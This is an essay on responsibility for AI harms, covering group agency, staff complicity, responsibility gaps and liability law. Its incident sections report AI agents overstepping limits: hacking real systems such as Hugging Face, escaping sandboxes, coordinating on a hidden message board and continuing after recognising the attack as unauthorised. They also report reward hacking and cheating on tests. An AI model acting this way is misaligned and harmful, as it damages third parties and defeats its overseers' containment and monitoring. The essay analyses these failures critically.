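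Sometimes a company makes a bad decision even though none of its members reasons badly. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit use voting puzzles to show how a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three executives must decide whether to delay a launch. They agree that they should delay if and only if the model has a dangerous flaw and a delay would fix it.

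| Executive | Is the flaw dangerous? | Would a delay fix it? | Delay the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of research | Yes | No | No |
| Head of product | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose a majority at a company thinks a flaw is dangerous, a majority thinks a delay would fix it, and a majority votes to launch. If nobody who voted to launch held both beliefs, none of them ignored a danger they thought they could fix. But the company did ignore such a danger if its majority votes count as its judgements.

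List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what it does. An AI company with a safety department, a board and the power to cancel a launch seems to qualify. Holding the company responsible also gives its victims someone to blame when no individual did anything bad enough to explain the harm. But it doesn't excuse the executives, who could have noticed that their answers were inconsistent. Whoever designed the voting procedure could have prevented the problem by making the launch depend on the two findings.

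Executives usually deserve the largest share of blame for a reckless release. They set the release date, see the warnings from every department and can overrule objections. They also decide whether to seek an agreement with rivals, which an engineer can't do alone. Capabilities staff, who make the models more powerful, have less authority but do the work that creates the danger. Most could find other jobs more easily than George could. Someone who trains a new model after reading its predecessor's alarming test results has less excuse than someone who manages payroll.

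Safety staff try to reduce the danger but may also make the company look more trustworthy than it is. Those at Cedar who objected to skipping the tests are not to blame for the decision. But if their managers kept overruling them, they would eventually have to ask whether staying did any good.

### Joining a company that may do harm

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this question before he joined Anthropic. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had studied AI risk for years, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He said publicly that he saw a double-digit chance of AI destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

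Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He does not think its medical and economic benefits justify the present danger. He would prefer an enforced agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to do so safely. But he thinks some developers would refuse to join any agreement, so Anthropic can't assume others will stop if it does. He expects Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

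He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. It contributed to the race, but a leading company can also study the most capable models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but warned that this thought experiment can mislead people who forget to ask what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

He was less sure of this conclusion than he wanted to be, but he based his decision instead on whether his own work there would do good. He knew people at organisations he considered more harmful than Anthropic, and thought some of them were right to work there.

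This distinction is reasonable. If a company adds two points of risk and a safety researcher removes a hundredth of a point, she makes people slightly safer even though the company endangers them. Carlsmith accepts that the usual presumption is the opposite, since a new employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing. To work out her own effect, the researcher also has to subtract the risk that the next candidate would have removed, and any harm she does by attracting talented people to the company's other teams. If the next candidate would have removed almost as much risk, even a small harm of this kind could outweigh the remaining benefit.

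Carlsmith planned to accept shares in Anthropic, at least at first, while acknowledging that they could bias him. Another researcher objected that someone who might have to judge a model unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by doing so. An Anthropic employee replied that he never noticed his shares influencing his advice. Others pointed out that people are not aware of everything that influences them. An employee who believes that his well-paid job makes the world safer should therefore ask for better evidence of that than he would if the job paid badly.

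### Should people shame the staff?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks years of polite reasoning like Carlsmith's have failed. In a dispute on LessWrong, he urged people to condemn as evil those who lead, staff and fund the race to superintelligence, and to ostracise them until they quit and blow the whistle. He included safety staff, whose work he dismissed as a performance. He argued that nobody would believe warnings of extinction from people who refused to condemn those responsible. He also said stigma had helped campaigns against slavery and landmines.

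Several people who shared his fears objected to the word "evil". One cited a Talmudic story about Rabbi Meir, who prayed for the death of some hooligans until his wife told him to pray for an end to their sins instead. Another thought that most staff at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but that many of them would have behaved decently in other circumstances. This reasoning resembles the problem of luck in circumstances, though these critics used it to avoid condemning people's characters without excusing their acts.

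An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities also took part. He believed his work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but put the chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%. He thought working at an AI company showed less of a moral failing than working for a tobacco company. Miller replied that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while superintelligence could kill eight billion. The employee answered that it makes no sense to judge people by that calculation if they don't share the beliefs behind it.

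His work is still hard to defend on his own estimate without more information. Suppose it has a 75% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 25% chance of increasing it by another. On average it helps only if the possible increase is less than three times the possible reduction. He calls the bad case "immensely harmful" but does not say how it compares with the good one. If the harm would be ten times the benefit, he should stop, even though he is probably doing good. He has been more open about his doubts than most people in his position, and he is not reckless if he has good grounds for thinking the odds favour his work, but he knows about the danger and so can't later plead ignorance.

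Another participant argued that even people who don't know about a danger can bear some responsibility. If someone works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud, they should help its victims, whether or not they suspected anything. This is a duty to repair harm, like Birch's towards the hospital, and people can accept it without thinking that every employee of a fraudulent company is wicked.

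It is also unclear whether stigma would work. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that such attacks, including a comparison with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, did not make him want to talk to the people behind them. Stigma may also drive out the wrong employees. Those who care most about whether others think they are ethical would probably leave first, and companies could replace them with people who don't care, as the laboratory would have replaced George. Another commenter said that campaigns against weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels had targeted companies and their leaders and had mostly left researchers alone. Company leaders are also a fairer target for AI's critics, because a chief executive can cancel a launch, while most of the staff can only refuse to help with it.

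## Who answers when an AI system acts against instructions

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The company could therefore say that the software made the harmful decision on its own. Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame in such cases.

### The responsibility gap

People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control its behavior. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this reasoning fails for machines that learn. Such a machine follows rules that nobody wrote, and its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, so they lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. The machine is not a moral agent either, so Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible, and called this a "responsibility gap".

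Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The commander did not choose the target, and the programmers could not predict the choice. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Since he held that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

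Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, raise the same worry about AI agents with reckless attitudes to risk. In their example, two diners agree about which restaurant is better and how likely they are to get a table there, but one tries his luck and the other books the duller place because they weigh possible losses differently. An AI agent must also weigh losses somehow, and its developer can set or limit how. The developer may therefore be answerable for the agent's recklessness even if it could not have predicted any particular reckless act.

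Matthias's argument also seems to require too much foresight. The owner of a badly fenced kennel doesn't know which dog will bite which neighbour, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. On Fischer and Tognazzini's view, a general belief that somebody might get hurt is enough. Developers have had much more warning than that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) illustrates reward hacking with a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which a program learned to keep collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

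People who cannot predict what a system will do usually know they can't, so critics can blame them for running it anyway. Sparrow's own conclusion follows this reasoning. Applying it to every unpredictable system would be too strict, since a chatbot with no tools can do little damage by itself. The reasoning is stronger for an agent with hacking skills and a way to reach the internet. Developers may need to run such an agent to learn what it can do, but they are then responsible for how well they contain it.

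Developers who don't control each of an agent's acts can still control whether it runs. OpenAI's agents ran on its own computers, and its staff could stop them, as they did on 19 July.

Even where nobody is at fault, somebody can take responsibility, as Wolf recommends. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic links this to the engineering custom of the blameless postmortem, in which staff explain what went wrong without singling anybody out, so that people will report their mistakes. Taking responsibility gives the victims somebody to turn to and probably leads to better repairs. But it leaves open whether anyone was at fault, which the victims may also want to know.

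### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden data. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

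Many of these agents were working on tasks that nobody could have completed. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents soon worked out the hidden data by cheating, but they wrongly assumed the scoring software would check how they had got it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI had not installed such a check.

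All this would have been hard to predict. The agents used flaws in other companies' software that nobody had known about, and one of the outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. But OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings before 8 July. Without those warnings, OpenAI would look a little like Birch, the careful company whose system had a flaw that no test could reveal.

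| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
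| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked an internal service offline, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it | Staff blocked the known routes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

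By early July, then, OpenAI's staff had already seen this type of failure, when agents communicated and reached the internet without permission. The later investigation also found that in May agents had used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials in work unrelated to the July attack, though staff may not have known that at the time.

The leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board, but the people who had responded to the alert on 27 June did. OpenAI as a company therefore had the information it needed, even if the people deciding whether to resume the tests did not. That may reduce their blame, but it does not excuse the company, which decides how its staff pass on warnings. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company could have had such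 a rule in June, because it requires no new science.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to tests that started later. The worse mistake was probably to resume testing without finding out why agents were communicating. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day, and they differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", whereas the summary admits fault by saying they "should have".

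OpenAI also failed to use a precaution it already had. It was monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents that wrote code for its staff, but not of the models in these tests. The company had a reason to switch off some safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may slightly overstate how much the system would have helped, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and an alert is only useful if somebody acts on it.

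The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, along with some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement before anybody knew who was behind it. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

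Once OpenAI made the connection, it acted quickly. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

METR's outside investigation confirms how the agents behaved but reveals little about how OpenAI behaved. Three investigators spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June and excluded the warnings in May. Its own inquiry and planned repairs were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any removal important to the conclusions. METR also admits it worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected some of its wording. It stands by its findings, but they can't settle whether OpenAI's managers were careless.

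### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic started looking through its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It told Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, then made the cases public on 30 July. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

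The word "disobeyed" fits these incidents badly. In the tests, Claude was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but the instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have internet access, and it attacked real companies as if they were part of the exercise.

According to Anthropic's July report, the most serious of the three cases was Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The report said the model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. A later Anthropic assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get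 into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn this judgement, saying it relied too much on Claude's own account of what it believed. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that it might do harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models reason about evidence in a biased way and are recklessly willing to cause harm to finish a task.

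Anthropic should answer for what went wrong whether the fault lay in the test environment, which it should have checked, or in the model, which it trained. It could share the blame with Irregular only if the fault lay in the test environment.

Anthropic had some warning about the model, having already reported milder recklessness, such as an earlier model searching for users' credentials. Its tests before release revealed nothing as serious as these incidents, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. Anthropic failed to anticipate such a situation, but it was not obviously careless.

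The connection to the internet is harder to excuse. Anthropic says that checking it before the tests, or watching the records during them, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Clearer instructions might also have helped. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. These precautions would have taken little effort, and a developer could have thought of them without predicting anything specific about Claude.

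Anthropic's response is harder to fault than OpenAI's, because there is no sign that staff saw a warning and ignored it, though nobody was watching closely enough to see one. The earliest of the three cases went unnoticed for about three months, and the one from January for about seven. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the cases. Anthropic describes its review as proactive, and no victim had complained, but it began the review because a rival had owned up.

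The internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real, and Anthropic's July report presented this as a hopeful sign. But when researchers reran the model from parts of the record, it usually kept attacking. Anthropic now says the model may have stopped by luck, so the company deserves little credit for the outcome.

Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The models may behave differently when the targets are real. But if one of them attacks a real system in this way, Anthropic won't be able to say it couldn't have foreseen the attack.

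### Outcome, effort and response

Both companies had a bad outcome, but neither can say, as Birch could, that it had taken every available precaution.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Agents broke into Hugging Face and other systems | Models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents |
| Effort | Did not run existing monitors on the tests | Did not check the internet connection or watch the tests as they ran |
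| Response to warnings | Let a test continue in June and resumed testing in July without understanding the agents' communication | No known warning ignored |
| Response after discovery | Told the victim the same day and the public a day later | Began telling victims three days after finding the first cases, but at first judged its models too favourably |

OpenAI's agents did more elaborate damage, but the company's clearest fault was how it responded to warnings. Anthropic's was a lack of effort before the tests began. The simplicity of Anthropic's mistake does not make the fault smaller, because it also made the mistake easy to prevent. OpenAI at least had to contend with flaws in other people's software that nobody had found.

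Axios reports that Meta has said its models also hacked real systems in pre-release tests. That establishes a bad outcome, but to judge Meta's effort or response, an investigator would need to know when staff first saw signs of trouble, what they did next, and how long the victims waited to hear about it.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic had trained a model that did things its testers had not authorised, and the institute had chosen to run it on a live network without the usual safeguards, so each may bear some responsibility. How much depends on what Anthropic had told the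 institute about the model and how closely the institute was monitoring it.

It is also unclear how far training caused any of this behaviour. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that training then reinforced them. It says only that this may have contributed to the behaviour. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of its models' biased reasoning but found none. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforce misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. That would take weeks or months and much deeper access than METR had at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks.

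If investigators find that a company repeatedly rewarded its agents for getting around restrictions, and that staff could see this happening, the company would be more to blame than its own reports suggest. If nobody could have noticed the cause, the company could be blamed only for how it handled containment and response.

### Calling the agents "rogue"

Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "rogue models" had hacked another company. Critics object that such language makes the machine the culprit. A model cannot compensate anybody or change a company's rules, so people who direct their anger at it may leave alone the managers who can.

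The agents had used an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2026), Modal's technology chief said that the customer had left the application open to anyone, that "the rogue agent" had used it, and that Modal's own platform was secure. The statement does not mention the company that was running the agent. Modal had every right to defend itself, but a reader who saw only this statement could think that the agent belonged to nobody.

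People can describe an AI agent's behaviour as "rogue" without excusing anyone. In the 1990s, newspapers called Nick Leeson a rogue trader after his hidden losses destroyed Barings Bank, but investigators still criticised the managers who had failed to supervise him. Similarly, someone can call an agent rogue and still ask why OpenAI let the June test continue.

The description also has to be accurate. In records that OpenAI published, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part because they judged it unethical. These records do not fit well with an early article in Fortune (2026), published a month before them, which suggested that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. The article quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". "Rogue" is a reasonable word for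 agents that went beyond limits they had recognised. It is less accurate for Anthropic's models, which were attacking because somebody had asked them to, even if some of them ignored signs that they had the wrong target.

But the word is misleading if it suggests that the agents abandoned their training. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Axios reports that training sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods when their proper tools were missing or broken. A developer that rewards such behaviour in training can't simply disclaim responsibility when it leads to harm.

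Willison files the case under "accidental-cyberattacks", a label with the opposite weakness. It correctly implies that OpenAI did not intend an attack, but people may take "accidental" to mean that nobody was careless. Neither label does much harm if the writer also names the company and explains what its staff knew.

### Sorting ordinary workplace incidents

In most AI failures, nobody would call the software rogue. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to work out how often developers are responsible for failures at work. They used a language model to pick out 286 workplace incidents from 1,256 cases in a public database of AI incidents. In 214 of these, AI had performed at least one of the tasks in their survey, such as researching case law or analysing employment records.

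They call a system misaligned if its traits differed from those workers wanted for the task, which is not what alignment means elsewhere in this debate. They compared 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical and imaginative, or fast and explainable. They counted a trait as a cause if the language model classified the incident as one that would not have happened with the opposite trait. By this test, misalignment caused 179 of the 214 incidents (about 84%). Two researchers checked a sample of 100 incidents and mostly agreed with the model's classifications.

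To decide whether developers were responsible, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues compared the preferences of workers and developers for each task:

- If workers wanted one trait and developers preferred the opposite, they attributed the failure to developers.
- If both groups wanted the same trait and the system still lacked it, they attributed the failure to other causes.

One incident can involve several tasks, so they counted each task separately. Of the 378 cases in which misalignment contributed to an incident, they attributed 293 to developers and 85 to other causes. They report the developers' share as 73.6%, although these counts give 77.5%. The share was 79% in human resources, but 44% in customer service and 45% in engineering. Most often, developers differed from workers by preferring basic or fast systems when workers wanted precise or explainable ones.

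One example is the software Amazon used to manage delivery drivers. It dismissed drivers based largely on punctuality, with little human review, and penalised some for traffic and bad weather. Human resources workers in the survey wanted an explainable system for this kind of task, while developers put more weight on speed. The rule therefore attributes the failure to developers.

The 197 developers in the survey had not built Amazon's software or, as far as anyone knows, any of the other systems in the incidents. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues write of traits that developers "deliberately designed", but they measured the preferences of other developers. Amazon's engineers may have wanted an explainable system and been overruled by managers who wanted a cheap one. The researchers say that developers' choices reflect the priorities of the companies they work for. Their results are better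 evidence that developers and workers want different things than that particular developers were at fault.

Even a developer who really did prefer the wrong trait may not deserve blame. The rule doesn't account for whether the developer could have known what workers needed, or what it would have cost to provide it. The rule can also clear developers who do deserve blame. Suppose a company wants its legal research tool to be precise, as lawyers do, but never tests it, and the tool invents court cases. Because the company and the lawyers both wanted precision, the failure would count as having other causes under the rule.

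## How the law treats careful conduct and harmful results

Courts have long had to decide whether careful people should pay for the harm they cause, and their answers differ by activity. Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries separate contractual duties of means from duties of result, a distinction usually credited to the jurist René Demogue's work in the 1920s. Doctors normally have a duty of means. France's highest civil court held in 1936 that a doctor promises attentive care that follows current science, but not a cure. A railway has a duty of result, because it promises to deliver its passengers unharmed.

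The distinction matters most in deciding who must prove what. A patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor's care fell short. An injured passenger only has to show that the injury happened on the journey, and the railway must then pay unless it proves that it could neither foresee nor prevent the cause.

Courts tend to find a duty of result when the person making the promise controls most of what can go wrong. Aligning a very capable model fails that test, as curing a patient does, because nobody knows a reliable method. But a developer can largely control whether a computer is connected to the internet, much as a railway can control whether a train reaches the next station. A hospital buying an AI system could therefore reasonably demand a guarantee that the system will have no internet access, but only careful testing for hidden flaws.

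Contracts protect the people who sign them. The patients hurt by Birch's system had no contract with Birch, so they would have to rely on the general law of accidents, which English-speaking countries call tort law.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Most tort claims for accidents depend on negligence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the state's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. This is an effort standard, but only people who have suffered harm can claim damages, so Dogwood would have to pay but Birch and Cedar would not.

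In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a way to decide how much care is enough. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the loss an accident would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

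B < P × L.

Economists usually apply the formula to the difference a precaution makes. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. The tests would reduce the expected loss by 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, twice their cost, so skipping them would be negligent.

The answer changes if people disagree about how much the tests would help.

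| Fall in the chance of the loss | Expected saving | Negligent to skip the $50 million tests? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 million | No |
| 0.5 percentage points | $50 million | Borderline |
| 1 percentage point | $100 million | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | $500 million | Yes |

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than this, so each side could find a respectable expert to testify for the row it preferred. In practice, judges and juries seldom make this calculation. They ask what a reasonable person would have done, which makes the disagreement less visible without resolving it.

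Courts also normally require the victim to show that the developer's fault probably caused the harm. Suppose the tests would have cut the risk from 3% to 2%. Two of every three losses that occur without the tests would have happened anyway, so the tests would have had only a one-in-three chance of preventing any particular loss. A victim with no better evidence would therefore lose, even though the developer was negligent.

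A court can find a company careless even if the company followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932 Judge Hand heard a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and hardly any other tugs carried one. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Radios were cheap, and one company had already fitted them, so he could tell what better practice looked like. It is harder for a court to blame an AI developer for lacking a safeguard that nobody has built than for failing to use one it already had. OpenAI, for example, ran monitors on its coding agents but not on its hacking tests.

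Negligence law works worst for the largest disasters. Someone who values a human life at $10 million would value even a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction at $80 billion. By Hand's formula, a developer that skipped a $50 billion precaution with that effect would be negligent, because the precaution cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. But if humanity went extinct, no one could sue the developer.

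A disaster can have this effect without killing everyone. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a company worth $20 billion could spend $1 billion to cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $10 billion in expectation, but it would save the company only $200 million, because the company can't lose more than it has.

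In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil identifies another gap. To prove negligence, a claimant has to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law that step can't simply be a decision not to build or deploy the system. So even if the remaining risk was too great for Birch to release its system, a negligence claim by the hospital's patients would probably fail.

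### Strict liability

Some activities make people liable for harm however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of someone who blasts dynamite near other people and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. American courts apply this rule, called strict liability, to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Such an activity must be uncommon and carry a large, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

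Weil thinks courts could treat the training and deployment of unpredictable, hard-to-control AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Developers' own warnings would help a claimant, because a company that says nobody knows how to control superintelligence would struggle to argue that ordinary care makes building it safe. It would be harder to show that the activity is uncommon, because millions of people use chatbots. A court would probably have to define the activity narrowly, as training frontier models or running agents with hacking tools.

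If Birch harms someone despite doing everything it could, somebody has to bear the loss. The victim did nothing wrong either, and Birch chose to create the risk and hoped to profit from it. That is a reason to make Birch pay, even though it may seem unfair.

In 1980, Shavell gave an economic reason for the rule. If courts can measure care accurately, negligence and strict liability both encourage people to take the right precautions. But a careful defendant pays nothing under negligence, so it has no reason to consider whether to continue the activity.

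Suppose Birch has taken every worthwhile precaution and still faces a 5% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, an expected loss of $500 million. It expects to earn $300 million from the release. Under negligence law, it keeps the $300 million even if the harm occurs, so it releases the system. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $200 million, so it doesn't. Strict liability thus makes a developer consider whether to take the risk, which negligence law mostly doesn't do.

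Critics of strict liability can use the same arithmetic. If Birch's customers would gain another $400 million that Birch couldn't charge them for, the release would be worth $700 million to society, more than the expected harm, but strict liability would still stop it. Someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for medicine would expect the uncharged benefits of advanced AI to be enormous and worry that the rule makes developers too cautious.

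### Judging effort by results

Under strict liability, courts also don't have to find out how careful a developer was. In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström studied a similar problem, in which an employer wants a worker to try hard but can't watch him. If she could see his effort, she should pay for that and ignore luck. Because she can't, she should base his pay on anything that carries information about his effort, including results. This gives him a reason to try, but it also exposes him to bad luck.

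A court judging a frontier developer is in roughly the employer's position because it sees the damage clearly but learns about the testing mainly from the company's own records and experts. Strict liability lets the court leave the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows most about which ones are worth buying and will pay damages if it chooses badly.

But where care makes little difference to how often systems fail, making developers pay for failures mainly punishes bad luck. A court that can read complete records of a company's tests should also use them to judge its effort, just as an employer should use the best evidence she has of a worker's effort.

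### Weil's proposal for disasters nobody could pay for

Strict liability alone cannot make a developer pay in full for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or causes human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when a related, smaller accident occurs, so that developers pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists two other parts of his framework: strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

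For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a similar catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the company face that cost in advance, a court would have to charge $10 billion in punitive damages each time the smaller accident happened, since it happens only 1% of the time. If a hundred companies took this risk, about one would have the accident and pay $10.1 billion, while the others would pay nothing. Deterrence depends on the expected payment, which is the same for every company when it decides to release, but the company that had the accident might well object that the others paid nothing.

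The result also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. If it were one in a million, the punitive damages would fall to $100 million.

Weil accepts that existing law doesn't allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks judges could change both rules, but that legislation is more likely to succeed. Legislators could also announce the rules before the first accident, which courts cannot do, and they could require insurance. A developer would need to convince an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover at a price the developer could afford. This would help most where a company's leaders underestimate the danger, because the insurer would have its own money at stake. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and if they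 refused to sell policies, the requirement would become a ban.

Replying to comments on his summary, Weil concedes that the scheme depends on warning shots, smaller accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is the first serious failure, there will be no earlier accident to sue over. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. He would therefore tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the small accidents would help prevent the catastrophe, which would be hard for a court to estimate.

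Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that regulation works better when the harm could exceed what companies can pay. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, so his argument gives each side some support.

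### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products first marketed after 8 December 2026. It keeps Europe's existing principle of liability without fault, as IBF Solutions' *The new EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2024) explains, but now defines software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

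A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court looks at the product, including any ability to keep learning after release, and at its foreseeable uses. It doesn't consider how hard the manufacturer tried. A system that disables a hospital's computers would almost certainly fail this test, whether Birch or Dogwood made it.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they make a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

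Birch would rely on a defence for undiscoverable defects. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This resembles a defence of effort, but it depends on what science could have revealed rather than on what the company did. If Dogwood's flaw had been as hard to find as Birch's, Dogwood could have used the defence too, even though it skipped the tests.

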